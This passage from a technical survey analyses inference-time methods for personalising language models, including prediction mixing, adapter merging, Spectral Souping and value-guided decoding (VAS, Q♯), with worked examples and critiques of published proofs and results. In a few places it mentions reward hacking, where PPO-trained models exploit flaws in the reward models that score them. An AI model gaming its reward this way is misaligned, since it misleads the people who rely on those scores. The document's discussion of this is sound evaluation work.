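For the short answer, 0.741^0.9 × 0.006^0.1 is about 0.46. The other two products are 0.21 and 0.05, and dividing all three by their total gives the third column, which matches Ana's optimum. An ordinary weighted average of the probabilities gives too much probability to the detailed answer, since a high probability from one expert is enough to keep an answer likely. In a product, a low probability from either expert counts against the answer, which favours compromises such as the medium one.

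The experts must all be trained with the same β. If each expert i has its own βᵢ, the exponent becomes w₁r₁/β₁ + … + wₙrₙ/βₙ, so an expert with half the penalty has twice the intended influence. Stopping the experts at different stages of training could have a similar effect.

The KL penalty is also necessary. Without it, an expert for the first reward might always give answer 1 and an expert for the second always answer 2. Answer 3 might be a good compromise and answer 4 a bad one, or the reverse, but the experts would be the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues use an example like this to show that no method that relies on the experts alone, including merging, can then find the compromise. With the penalty, an expert's probabilities for its less preferred answers still carry information about those answers' rewards.

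### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

No one can list every answer a language model might write, so in practice the mixing happens at each token. If the text so far is s and the next token is a, the rule becomes

π(a | s) ∝ π₁(a | s)^w₁ · … · πₙ(a | s)^wₙ

This is the same as taking a weighted average of the experts' logits. But the whole-answer result does not hold exactly here, because the rule rescales the product at every step by a factor that depends on s.

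The difference matters in this example with invented numbers. An answer begins with token A or token B, and the base model gives each a probability of 50%. A has two equally likely endings, which score (1, 0) and (0, 1) for conciseness and detail. B has one ending, which scores (0.6, 0.6). A user who weights conciseness and detail equally values either answer starting with A at 0.5 and the answer starting with B at 0.6. With β = 0.25, the optimal model for this user starts with B 60% of the time.

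Yet both experts start with A 72% of the time, because each then nearly always continues to the ending that scores 1 on its own reward. The mixture therefore also starts with A 72% of the time. After A, the experts continue to different endings, and the mixture splits evenly between the two, both of which are worse for this user than the answer that starts with B. In this example, mixing token by token gives an average reward of 0.53, which is lower than the base model's 0.55 and the optimum of 0.56.

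Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers would have avoided the mistake. After A, each of the two endings is very unlikely under one of the experts, so their products are 0.13 each and total only 0.27. After B, the total is 1. The whole-answer product keeps the low total as a penalty on starting with A, whereas the token rule removes the penalty by scaling the total back up to 1.

The general form of the error involves the value of a piece of text under reward i,

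Vᵢ(s) = β · log Σ π₀(y | s) · exp(rᵢ(s, y)/β)

where the sum runs over all possible endings y. This is a kind of average over future rewards that leans towards the best endings. An optimal expert's next-token probability is π₀(a | s) · exp((Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s))/β), so the mixture scores each token by w₁V₁(s, a) + … + wₙVₙ(s, a). The user's optimum scores it by the value computed from w·r, which is never higher than that weighted sum, and is lower when the rewards disagree about the endings. Token-level mixing therefore overrates beginnings that leave room for each expert to go its own way. It becomes exact at the last token, when there are no endings left to disagree about.

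Shi and colleagues' algorithm, multi-objective decoding (MOD), looks for the answer with the highest product rather than sampling from the mixture. Their central theorem is that no answer with at least as much weighted reward as this one is more probable under the base model. If one were, it would have a higher product.

The theorem holds for a search over whole answers, but MOD searches token by token. In the example, a greedy search, which always takes the best next token, would start with A. A beam search with two beams, which keeps two candidate beginnings, would find the answer that starts with B, whose product is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for each of the others. The algorithm allows several beams, but Shi and colleagues used only one in their experiments with PPO and DPO experts. They acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

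They also bound the loss from using experts that aren't quite optimal. If every expert's log-probability for every answer is within L of the optimum, and the KL divergence from the base model to each expert, trained or optimal, is at most C, the mixture falls short by at most 2·exp(C)·L, with the reward measured in units of β. For C = 1 and L = 0.1, the limit is 0.54. For C = 5, it is about 30, which is too large to be informative. The condition on L is also hard to meet, because small errors in log-probability add up over hundreds of tokens. The bound also leaves out the error from working token by token.

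### How prediction mixing compared with merging

Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaMA2-7B, using PPO to train an expert for each reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, they varied the balance between quality and faithfulness in steps of 0.1. The trade-off curve for prediction mixing generally lay above those for merging and for models trained directly on each weighted reward. They then trained experts for helpful, harmless and humorous replies. Mixing beat merging for each pair of these rewards, but direct training did better than mixing at balancing harmlessness against humour.

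The best-known result for prediction mixing is a 12.8% gain over merging. It comes from a single setting, with equal weight on all three rewards, where the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.44. The percentage means little because the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but reduce the gain to 3.6%. Prediction mixing beat merging in seven of the ten settings that mixed all three rewards. Merging won the other three, all with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 or more.

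The individual scores raise another problem. The table shows how well several models would serve a user who weights the three rewards equally. The averages are calculated from the scores that Shi and colleagues report.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction mixing, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merging, equal coefficients | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
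| Merging, coefficients (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| Humour expert alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Merging with λ = w is a poor choice here, since putting most of the weight on the humour expert raises the average from 0.39 to 0.61. Prediction mixing with the user's own weights has the same weakness, and the humour expert alone scores higher than both. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because the derivation maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and the humour expert may have moved far from the base model. But the 12.8% comes from comparing two settings that both score well below the best available. A fairer test would tune the coefficients for both methods.

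Reward models produced all these scores, and no human judged the answers. The PPO experts had also trained on the same reward models that later evaluated them. Shi and colleagues caution that higher rewards aren't conclusive evidence of better answers, because a model can exploit flaws in a reward model.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues mixed the predictions of models of different sizes, which cannot be merged. Mixing predictions only requires that the experts use the same set of tokens. They combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and safety and one on general feedback. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, respectively, the mixture solved 45% of the coding problems, against 42% for the coding model alone. It also raised the mathematics score from the coding model's 33 to 44, though one of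 the larger models scored 49.5 alone. With nearly equal weights, the mixture solved only 22% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. These experts don't share a base model, so the derivation doesn't cover them, and good weights have to be found by trial and error.

The main disadvantage of prediction mixing is that every expert with a non-zero weight has to run at every token, so three experts take about three times as much compute as one merged model. Experts that are adapters can share one copy of the base model in memory, but each still needs its own pass through the network. Shi and colleagues describe a less compute-intensive variant that trains small experts and uses the change in their logits to steer a larger model, which would then be the only large network to run.

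### Averaging adapters without mixing up their factors

Merging remains attractive when compute is limited, but with adapters it matters whether one averages the full updates BA or the factors B and A separately. Take two rank-one adapters, b₁a₁ and b₂a₂, where each b is a column and each a is a row. With λ = 1/2, averaging the full updates gives

½b₁a₁ + ½b₂a₂

Averaging the factors first and then multiplying gives

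½(b₁ + b₂) · ½(a₁ + a₂) = ¼b₁a₁ + ¼b₂a₂ + ¼b₁a₂ + ¼b₂a₁

Each adapter's own update has a coefficient of 1/4 instead of 1/2, just as λ became λ² in the two-layer counterexample. The other two terms pair one adapter's input direction with the other's output direction. With n adapters and equal coefficients, each adapter's own update has a coefficient of 1/n² instead of 1/n.

For example, suppose the first adapter reads the first coordinate of its input and writes to the first coordinate of its output, and the second adapter does the same with the second coordinate. For the input (1, 0), the average of the full updates adds (½, 0) to the output. The averaged factors add (¼, ¼), so half of the change goes to the wrong coordinate.

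The result of averaging the factors even depends on how training happened to split each update into factors. If b₂ = −b₁ and a₂ = −a₁, the two adapters make the same update because the minus signs cancel in the product. Averaging the full updates leaves that update unchanged, but averaging the factors gives zero.

Averaging the full updates doesn't require storing a full-sized matrix. Placing λ₁B₁ and λ₂B₂ side by side, and stacking A₁ on top of A₂, gives two thin matrices whose product is exactly λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂. The merged adapter has twice the rank of the originals. The server can also add it to the base model's weights once for each user.

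Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, compared the two approaches on LLaMA-3 8B, using adapters for six tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how much of each adapter's accuracy survived the merge. Combining the factors separately preserved 71.9% on average and combining the full updates 74.6%. (Both methods used scaled sums rather than averages with coefficients that add up to 1.)

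Even when the full updates are kept, adapters still conflict if they write to similar output directions for different purposes. Jeong and colleagues therefore place the updates side by side in one matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds a shared set of output directions ordered by strength. Each adapter's update becomes a sum over these directions. The method then learns a separate coefficient for each adapter and direction, so it can strengthen an adapter in one direction and weaken it in another. It preserved 80.3% of the adapters' accuracy.

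Much of the improvement seems to come from learning the coefficients rather than from aligning the adapters. AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns coefficients without separating the directions, reached 78.7% in the same comparison. The averages also hide large losses on individual tasks. On one of the six, the aligned merge kept only 46.8% of the adapter's accuracy, while the simple sum of updates kept 67.3%.

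It is unclear how much of this applies to preferences. Both methods learn their coefficients by making the merged model's predictions more confident on unlabelled examples. This is reasonable in classification, where a confident prediction is often correct, but confidence is a poor guide to whether a user will like an answer.

### Which adapters survive a merge

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, studied why some adapters lose more performance than others when merged. They defined an adapter's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen sets of other adapters. In one experiment, they took factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered incorrectly and trained a separate adapter to correct each answer. They kept the 639 adapters that succeeded, then measured how often the corrections remained after merging.

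The base model's existing knowledge was the strongest predictor of mergeability. Corrections survived more often when the base model had given the right answer almost as high a probability as its first choice. Mergeability had almost no correlation with the size of the update (0.10) or its largest singular value (0.09), which both measure how strongly the update changes the weights.

If the same holds for preferences, an adapter for a style that the base model can already almost produce, such as conciseness, should survive merging better than one for a style it rarely produces. Equal coefficients would then not give adapters equal influence. This is a guess, because Rahamim and colleagues tested facts and standard language tasks, not preferences.

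They also found that the most mergeable adapters kept their performance whatever they were merged with. This may not extend to personalised alignment, because corrections to unrelated facts are unlikely to conflict, whereas a concise expert and an informative one push the same answer in opposite directions. For preferences, performance probably depends on which experts are merged, as Rame and colleagues' results with dissimilar rewards suggest.

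### Spectral Souping

The methods so far need someone to supply the mixture weights, and using the user's preference weights directly can give poor results. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz et al., 2026) instead learns the mixture from the user's choices. Before any user arrives, the method trains K experts, which are adapters on a shared base model. Each expert is trained on pairs of answers ranked by a different preference. For a new user, the method keeps the experts fixed and learns only K mixture weights, λ₁ to λ_K.

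The combined model is a form of prediction mixing in which the base model also takes part:

combined logits = (1 − λ₁ − … − λ_K) · base logits + λ₁ · expert 1's logits + … + λ_K · expert K's logits

If the weights add up to 1, the base model drops out and the rule is the same as MOD's. A smaller sum keeps the result closer to the base model, and a negative weight on an expert steers the output away from that expert.

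To learn the weights λ, the system asks the user to choose between two answers. For each expert, it calculates how much the expert raises each answer's log-probability relative to the base model, then takes the difference between the two answers. These differences are the inputs to a logistic regression, and the user's choice is the label. Fitting λ is therefore a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The update takes little compute, but every expert has to process both answers first.

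The theory behind the method addresses the gap between whole answers and tokens. As shown above, the correct score for a token is generally not the sum of the experts' scores weighted by w, but some other combination may still come close. Chow and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that every reward is a linear function of ψ, the vector of features that the base model computes from the text. The second is that the distribution of future text depends only on the last L steps, which they justify by the model's limited context window. From these they derive that each expert's token score is also linear in ψ:

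Q_k(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · ν_k

where Q_k is the value, under reward k, of adding token a to the text s, and ν_k is a fixed vector for that reward. The score for a user's combined reward has a vector of its own, ν_w. If ν_w is a linear combination of the experts' vectors, some set of mixture weights reproduces the user's optimal model exactly.

Their theorem covers imperfect matches. The KL divergence between the optimal model and the mixture is at most a constant times the distance between ν_w and the nearest combination the method finds, after adjusting for scale. A second bound, on reward loss, adds a term for the mismatch between λ and the user's true weights w, and another for negative mixture weights. These extra terms can be nonzero even when the mixture is exactly right, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight. The proof also assumes rewards are non-negative.

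The linearity claim is the weakest part. The value of a piece of text is the logarithm of a sum over many endings, which is not usually linear in anything simple. One step of the proof replaces a sum of many exponentials with a single exponential, which generally requires more than the two stated assumptions. Even if linearity holds, a guarantee for every possible reward requires as many independent experts as ψ has dimensions. That number is typically in the thousands, while the experiments used between 15 and 32 experts.

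The example with tokens A and B also shows that a single learned set of weights can work for one prompt and fail for another. Giving each expert a weight of about −0.22 would reproduce the optimum exactly, because it turns the experts' shared bias towards A into a bias towards B. But on a prompt where conciseness and detail don't conflict, the same negative weights would steer away from both qualities, even though the user wants both.

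Chow and colleagues offer two ways to generate text from the mixture. The explicit version computes the combined logits directly. The implicit version draws a token from the base model and accepts or rejects it according to how much more probable the weighted experts make it. They describe the implicit version as efficient when the user's model is close to the base model, since few tokens are then rejected. It still has to run every expert to get its probability for the proposed token.

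The implicit version is also inexact with the suggested acceptance limit. Rejection sampling gives the right distribution only if the limit is at least as large as the highest ratio of target probability to base model probability, and the suggested limit is a typical ratio. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 50% each and the target gives them 90% and 10%, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. The suggested limit is then 0.6, so the first token always passes and the second passes a third of the time, which produces a split of 75% to 25%. A limit of 1.8 would give the correct split but reject about 44% of proposals.

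The experiments covered three tasks, all with simulated users:

| Task | Experts | Simulated users | Share of the score from per-user RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general prompts | 30 | Public reward models not used in training | 83% |
| Prompts for generating images | 32 | Models that score a whole five-turn session | 88% |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | A language model that applies different scoring rubrics | 72% |

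Per-user RLHF trains a separate model on each user's feedback, and Chow and colleagues treat it as a practical upper limit. The explicit version did slightly better than the implicit one in several settings. Both beat PAD, and both beat Personalized Soups even with its merge coefficients tuned. These comparisons appear only as curves. The baselines also leave out the unadapted base model and the base model prompted with the user's preference, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the base model alone reached 65% of the RLHF score in sleep coaching, for example, 72% would be a small improvement.

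Chow and colleagues also removed experts at random to see how many the method needs. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than seven experts for general prompts and fewer than five for image prompts. Sleep coaching had only 15 experts, and performance dropped sharply below 13. Each added expert increases the compute needed by the explicit version, which runs the base model and every expert for each token. With all 30 experts, it makes 31 passes through the network per token, compared with one for a merged model.

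## Guiding each token with a value function

Guided decoding with a value function runs the unchanged base model alongside a second network, whereas Spectral Souping runs many experts. The second network estimates from the unfinished text the reward that the finished answer will receive, and these estimates shift the next-token probabilities towards tokens that tend to lead to good answers. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, VAS, in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They suggested it for personalisation because a user can adjust the strength of the guidance without any retraining.

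### Training the value network

VAS samples answers from the frozen base model and scores each finished answer with a reward model. The value network then learns from these scores. It is a separate language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Han and colleagues trained only that layer and an adapter, and they needed the base model's output probabilities but not its parameters.

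The reward arrives at the end of an answer, yet the network also has to score beginnings. One could label every beginning with the reward that its answer eventually received. If the same beginning led to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the network would learn to predict 0.5. But each label depends on a single ending, so the labels are noisy. TD(λ), a standard method in reinforcement learning, reduces the noise by building each label partly from the network's own estimates later in the same answer. For the text sₜ, after t tokens of an answer with T tokens, the label is

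(1 − λ) · [V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + λ²V(sₜ₊₃) + …] + λ^(T−t−1) · r

where the sum stops just before the end and r is the reward of the finished answer. (This λ is unrelated to the merge coefficients.) With λ = 1, the label is simply the final reward. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95. The final reward then makes up 63% of the label ten tokens before the end, but only 0.6% a hundred tokens before it, so early text learns about the reward mainly through the estimates for later text. With λ = 0, where each label is just the next estimate, the guided summaries were slightly worse.

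The quality of the guidance depends on how accurate the estimates are. Han and colleagues measured this accuracy by completing each partial answer ten times and comparing the average reward with the network's prediction. Increasing the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples cut the squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the average reward of the guided answers from 0.29 to 0.41.

A network that scores all 32,000 possible next tokens in one pass would need far less compute during generation, but it did worse when tested, probably because the training data has so few examples of rare tokens that their scores stay close to arbitrary. VAS therefore adds one candidate token at a time to the text and scores the result.

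### Reweighting the next token

Scoring every token in the vocabulary this way would take too much compute, so VAS scores only the k tokens that the base model considers most probable. The new probabilities are

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(g·V(s, a)) for the top k tokens

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(g·V̄(s)) for all other tokens

where V̄(s) is the average of the k values and g is the guidance strength. With g = 0, the base model's probabilities stay as they are. Han and colleagues call this multiplier β, but it corresponds to 1/β in the KL-penalised objective, since strong guidance goes with a weak penalty.

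Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the value network scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With g = 2, the factors are exp(0.4) = 1.49, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(1.8) = 6.05. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.90, 0.82 and 0.60, and dividing by the total gives 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The third token is now more than twice as likely as before, though the first is still the most probable. With g = 5, the third token's probability would rise to 0.63.

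If k were 2, the third token would receive the average of the other two values, 0.35, and its probability would stay at about 0.1. So VAS can't promote a good token outside the top k. The average keeps the remaining tokens at roughly their original share. Without it, the result would depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point. If all the top k values were close to −3, for example, then with g = 2 their factors would be about 1/400, and the tokens with the lowest base-model probabilities would become 400 times more probable relative to the rest. Han and colleagues found that summaries got considerably worse without the average.

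In a test on conciseness with g fixed at 5, k values of 10 and 20 gave better results than 100 and 200, so a large k isn't needed. Han and colleagues suggest that a small k keeps the output closer to the base model, but they didn't adjust g for each k.

Several related methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text will have a certain attribute, and multiplies each token's probability by that prediction. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) independently develops nearly the same rule as VAS, and also presents a version that samples several blocks of tokens and keeps the one with the highest value. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) skips the value network and scores the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, although such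 models learn from finished answers.

### Expected reward and the exact optimum

Han and colleagues present their rule as the solution to the KL-constrained problem behind RLHF. In general it isn't. The exact solution for whole answers multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(g·r), with g = 1/β. Adding up the probabilities of all answers that continue the text s with token a gives the exact rule for a token:

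π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · E[exp(g·r)]

Here E is the average over the endings that the base model would write after a. VAS instead uses exp(g·E[r]), which averages the rewards before applying the exponential. The two factors are equal if every ending has the same reward. Otherwise the exact factor is larger, because the exponential gives extra weight to the best endings.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while the risky one leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so VAS keeps their probabilities at 50% each. With g = 2, the exact factor is exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe token and (exp(0) + exp(2))/2 = 4.19 for the risky one, which raises the risky token's probability to 61%.

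The exact rule favours the risky token because guidance continues after it. At the next step, both rules choose the good ending 88% of the time, which makes the risky token worth more than its average under the base model. VAS instead scores each token as if the base model would write the rest without guidance. In this example, VAS still achieves 90% of the possible improvement over the base model in the KL-penalised objective.

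Converted to the same scale as the reward, the exact factor becomes the value that appeared in the analysis of prediction mixing, which is easy to compare with the expected reward:

(1/g) · log E[exp(g·r)] ≈ E[r] + (g/2) · Var(r)

The approximation, which holds for small g, implies that the gap grows with the guidance strength and with the variance of the reward among the possible endings. As g increases, the exact value moves from the average reward of those endings towards the highest.

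The error in Han and colleagues' proof is that it optimises the choice at one step while ignoring how that choice changes which texts the model will face later and what it can gain from them. The identity they start from, which writes the gain in reward as a sum over all the steps of an answer, is correct. Mudgal and colleagues derive the same rule but make a weaker claim about it. Their objective weighs the expected reward of the next token against the KL divergence for that token alone, assuming the base model writes everything afterwards. The rule is exactly optimal for that objective, which they describe as more restrictive than the one used in RLHF.

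*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap can be large. In its example, one branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other gives 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.05. As g grows, the VAS rule selects the first branch more and more often, and its expected reward approaches 0.1. The exact rule increasingly selects the second branch and its rare good ending, so its expected reward approaches 1. If the base model chooses the branches equally often, the exact rule already selects the second one 84% of the time at g = 5, compared with 44% for VAS.

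### Why separately trained value functions can be added

Expected values have an advantage for personalisation, which is that they add up. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

E[w·r] = w₁E[r₁] + … + wₙE[rₙ]

One can therefore train a separate value function for each reward dimension and combine them during generation with any user's weights. For Ana, who weights conciseness at 0.9 and detail at 0.1, the combined value is 0.9 times the conciseness value plus 0.1 times the detail value. If the separate estimates are accurate, this sum equals the value function that VAS would have learned by training on Ana's own reward. Changing the weights requires no further training, and adding a reward dimension requires only one new value network.

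The exact values don't add in this way, which is why token-level prediction mixing went wrong in the earlier example with tokens A and B. For a user with equal weights, mixing started with A 72% of the time, although B led to the better answer. The exact value of A for each reward is based on the best ending for that reward, but no ending is best for both rewards.

In this case, VAS assigns A an expected value of 0.5 for each reward, so the weighted sum is also 0.5, compared with 0.6 for B. With g = 4, VAS starts with B 60% of the time, which is optimal because this user's combined reward after A is certain, even though the separate rewards are not. When the combined reward is uncertain, VAS still undervalues the risky option. Expected values can be combined without error, but they leave out the benefit of later guidance. Exact values for the separate rewards include that benefit, but they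 count it even where the rewards compete.

Mudgal and colleagues tried such a combination because guiding a model towards helpful and harmless replies also made its replies longer. They added a second scorer that penalised length during generation, which kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness. Making the same change with PPO or DPO would have needed a new training run.

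### How VAS did against trained models and best-of-128

Han and colleagues tested VAS on one-sentence summaries from SEAHORSE, a dataset of human-rated summaries. They worked on three qualities separately: attribution (whether the source supports everything in the summary), coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on the dataset, and the value network was the same size. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the VAS summary to the one from each competing method. GPT-4 had to choose one, so there were no ties.

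| Quality trained for | Against base model | Against PPO | Against PPO with tree search | Against FUDGE | Against best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 73.1% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 59.2% | 49.7% |
| Main ideas | 77.0% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.3% |
| Conciseness | 74.9% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| Average | 75.0% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 49.1% |

VAS never changes the base model, yet it clearly beat that model and did about as well as generating 128 summaries and keeping the best. It also beat PPO on average, even when PPO's model used a tree search with the same compute as VAS.

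But these win rates measure something broader than the three qualities. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to imitate the preferences of Diana, a cultivated lover of literature who cares a lot about grammar, and didn't mention attribution, coverage or conciseness. PPO reached a higher conciseness reward than VAS, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries. Han and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward model. Alternatively, PPO's summaries may really have been more concise, and GPT-4, imitating Diana, may have given more weight to other qualities.

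The dialogue experiments used Anthropic's dataset of conversations with pairs of answers labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. VAS beat DPO in 55% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and did about as well as best-of-128. DPO trained directly on the dataset's answer pairs, while VAS sampled new answers from the base model and scored them with a reward model, so the 55% partly reflects different training data. PPO did poorly on this task even after more than 20 combinations of settings were tried.

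VAS trained on these conversations also outperformed DPO on other material. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, VAS scored 4.29, compared with 3.91 for DPO and 3.38 for the base model. On multiple-choice medical questions, the base model answered 33.8% correctly, VAS 31.1% and DPO 25.9%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the base model had little medical skill for either method to degrade.

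The experiment most relevant to personalised alignment combined all three summary qualities. VAS added the three separately trained value functions with equal weights and achieved a better balance of rewards than Rewarded Soups, which averaged the parameters of three PPO models. It also beat PPO trained on the sum of the rewards, which kept switching between objectives and ended up favouring one. But VAS had already earned higher rewards than PPO on two of the three qualities individually, so its advantage over Rewarded Soups may come from better components rather than a better way of combining them. Han and colleagues also tested only equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the output follows a particular user's weights.

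### Length, formality and a closed model

In a separate experiment, which they describe as personalisation, Han and colleagues varied the guidance strength g for a single attribute. The base model wrote one-paragraph explanations of topics such as curtains or data compression. One value network estimated a reward based on the length of the finished answer, and another estimated the answer's formality, as scored by a small classifier. The average number of words fell steadily as g increased, so a user could in principle choose any length in that range.

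The evidence for formality consists of sample answers. The casual explanation of data compression opens with a pun and an apology for it, while the formal one reads like a reference book. The casual answer about peripheral vascular disease doesn't explain the condition and is just a single question about having no blood flow in one's arms and legs. The formality score doesn't reward content, so strong guidance can make answers less informative.

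No users took part in this experiment, so nobody stated a preference or judged whether the answers suited them. Han and colleagues chose the two attributes. They argue that finding a prompt for an exact degree of an attribute can take a lot of time and compute, but they didn't compare the controls with a prompt that asks for a formal answer of 50 words. The experiment shows that changing g adjusts the degree of a measurable style, but it doesn't show how to find the right setting for a particular person.

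Because VAS doesn't need the base model's parameters, Han and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through an interface. The task was to turn a request for a home into the right sequence of calls to a property search tool. They collected 8,000 requests with GPT-3.5's responses and trained a 1-billion-parameter value network on whether each response succeeded. During generation, they took the five most probable next tokens from the interface and chose the one with the highest combined score.

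| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with VAS |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

Combining VAS with a single example in the prompt gave the best result, but the example alone raised the success rate by 45 points, while VAS alone raised it by about 10. The task has a clear measure of success, which preferences usually lack. VAS works only where the provider reveals token probabilities.

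### Compute for every token

Let m be the compute that the base model needs to process a token, n the compute of the value network or reward model, and T the length of the answer. Han and colleagues give these estimates for one answer:

- a single trained model: T² · m
- VAS: T² · (m + k·n)
- best-of-N: N · T² · (m + n)

If the value network is as large as the base model and k = 20, VAS takes 21 times as much compute as the base model alone. Best-of-128 takes at least 128 times as much as the base model, even with a very small reward model, so VAS needs about a sixth of the compute of best-of-128. In a timing test on one GPU, VAS with k = 20 was about 4.4 times as fast as best-of-128, not counting the time to score the 128 answers.

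Guiding a 7-billion-parameter model with a value network of only 1 billion parameters reduces the total computation from 21 to about 4 times that of the base model. Han and colleagues tested this combination in dialogue, and GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the base model's in 68% of comparisons, though larger value networks did better. The two models came from different families. Combining families is easier here than in prediction mixing, where the experts must share a vocabulary, because a value network only has to return one number for a piece of text.

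Compute grows with the number of rewards. With n value networks of equal size for n rewards, each of the k candidates has to pass through all n networks. For three rewards and k = 20, the total is 61 times the base model's compute if each value network is as large as the base model, and about 10 times if each is a seventh of that size. Prediction mixing with three experts takes 3 times the base model's compute, and a merged model takes no more than the base model. VAS therefore uses much less compute than best-of-128, but still a lot for serving many users.

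Mudgal and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations by scoring whole blocks of tokens. Their model writes K alternative blocks, the value network scores each one once, and the highest-scoring block is added to the answer. In a test that rewarded long replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, token-by-token guidance hardly improved on the competing methods, while choosing among blocks of up to 32 tokens gave a substantial improvement, though it still didn't match best-of-N. Token-by-token guidance probably did worse because the value network's estimates are too noisy to separate two texts that differ by one token. Even with finished answers, the network picked the preferred one only 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model it learned from.

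### Corrections and improvements in 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, uses the exact value instead of the expected value. Its network learns the whole distribution of rewards that the base model's endings would receive, so E[exp(g·r)] can be calculated from it for any g. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer, the distribution is determined by the probability of success p, and the exact factor is 1 − p + p·exp(g).

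Q♯ also changes the training data. VAS trains its value network on text that the base model writes, but during generation the network has to score text that guidance has already altered. In Q♯, the guided model writes each training answer up to a random point, and the base model finishes it. The network is therefore trained on the kind of beginnings it will score during generation. The endings come from the base model because the formula requires it.

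On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B solved 69.1% without guidance, 77.8% when guided by expected values and 78.4% when guided by Q♯. On a harder set, Llama 3.1 8B solved 43.9%, 45.3% and 46.7%, respectively. Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than expected values, but it stayed much closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.65 rather than 6.39 on the first set and 8.69 rather than 26.8 on the harder one.

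The formulas help to explain the difference in KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues used the equivalent of g = 10 for Q♯. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. At that strength, guidance by expected values multiplies the odds in favour of the first token by exp(4), about 55. The exact rule multiplies them by only 1.8, because the second token still leaves a good chance of success and later guidance can steer towards it. Guidance by expected values can therefore push the model hard towards a token when the choice hardly matters yet, as well as undervaluing risky tokens.

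These tests used right-or-wrong rewards, so it is unclear how much the exact rule would help with preferences such as conciseness. Rewards for style may vary less among endings, which would make the improvement smaller. The exact value also depends heavily on rare, very high rewards. If one ending in a thousand scores 1 and the others 0, then at g = 10 that ending raises the factor from 1 to 23, but a sample of 100 endings misses it 90% of the time. If the reward model scored that ending too high by mistake, the exact rule will still steer towards it.

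*PITA* (2025) also proves that the exact value comes from the rewards of the base model's own endings. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) agrees, and gives the exact value its own symbol to avoid confusion with the usual optimal value function, which would score a text by its single best ending. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still presents the looser version, which uses the expected future reward as the score in the solution of the KL-penalised problem.

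Another line of work keeps the simple training method and repeats it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, sample four answers per prompt, train a value network on their rewards, use it to guide the generation of better answers and then train on those. They compared two rounds of this with VAS in dialogue, with a value network of 1 billion parameters guiding Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's. (Their description of the metric doesn't mention ties.)

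| Method | Win rate against the base model | Training compute per batch, relative to VAS |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 64.85% | 1 |
| VAS | 68.49% | 1 |
| DPO | 72.45% | 16 |
| Repeated training | 77.52% | 8 |

Here DPO did better than VAS, the reverse of what Han and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which trains on new answers from the base model, so DPO had the same kind of data as VAS. With 300 test conversations, though, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 9-point difference between VAS and repeated training is less likely to be.

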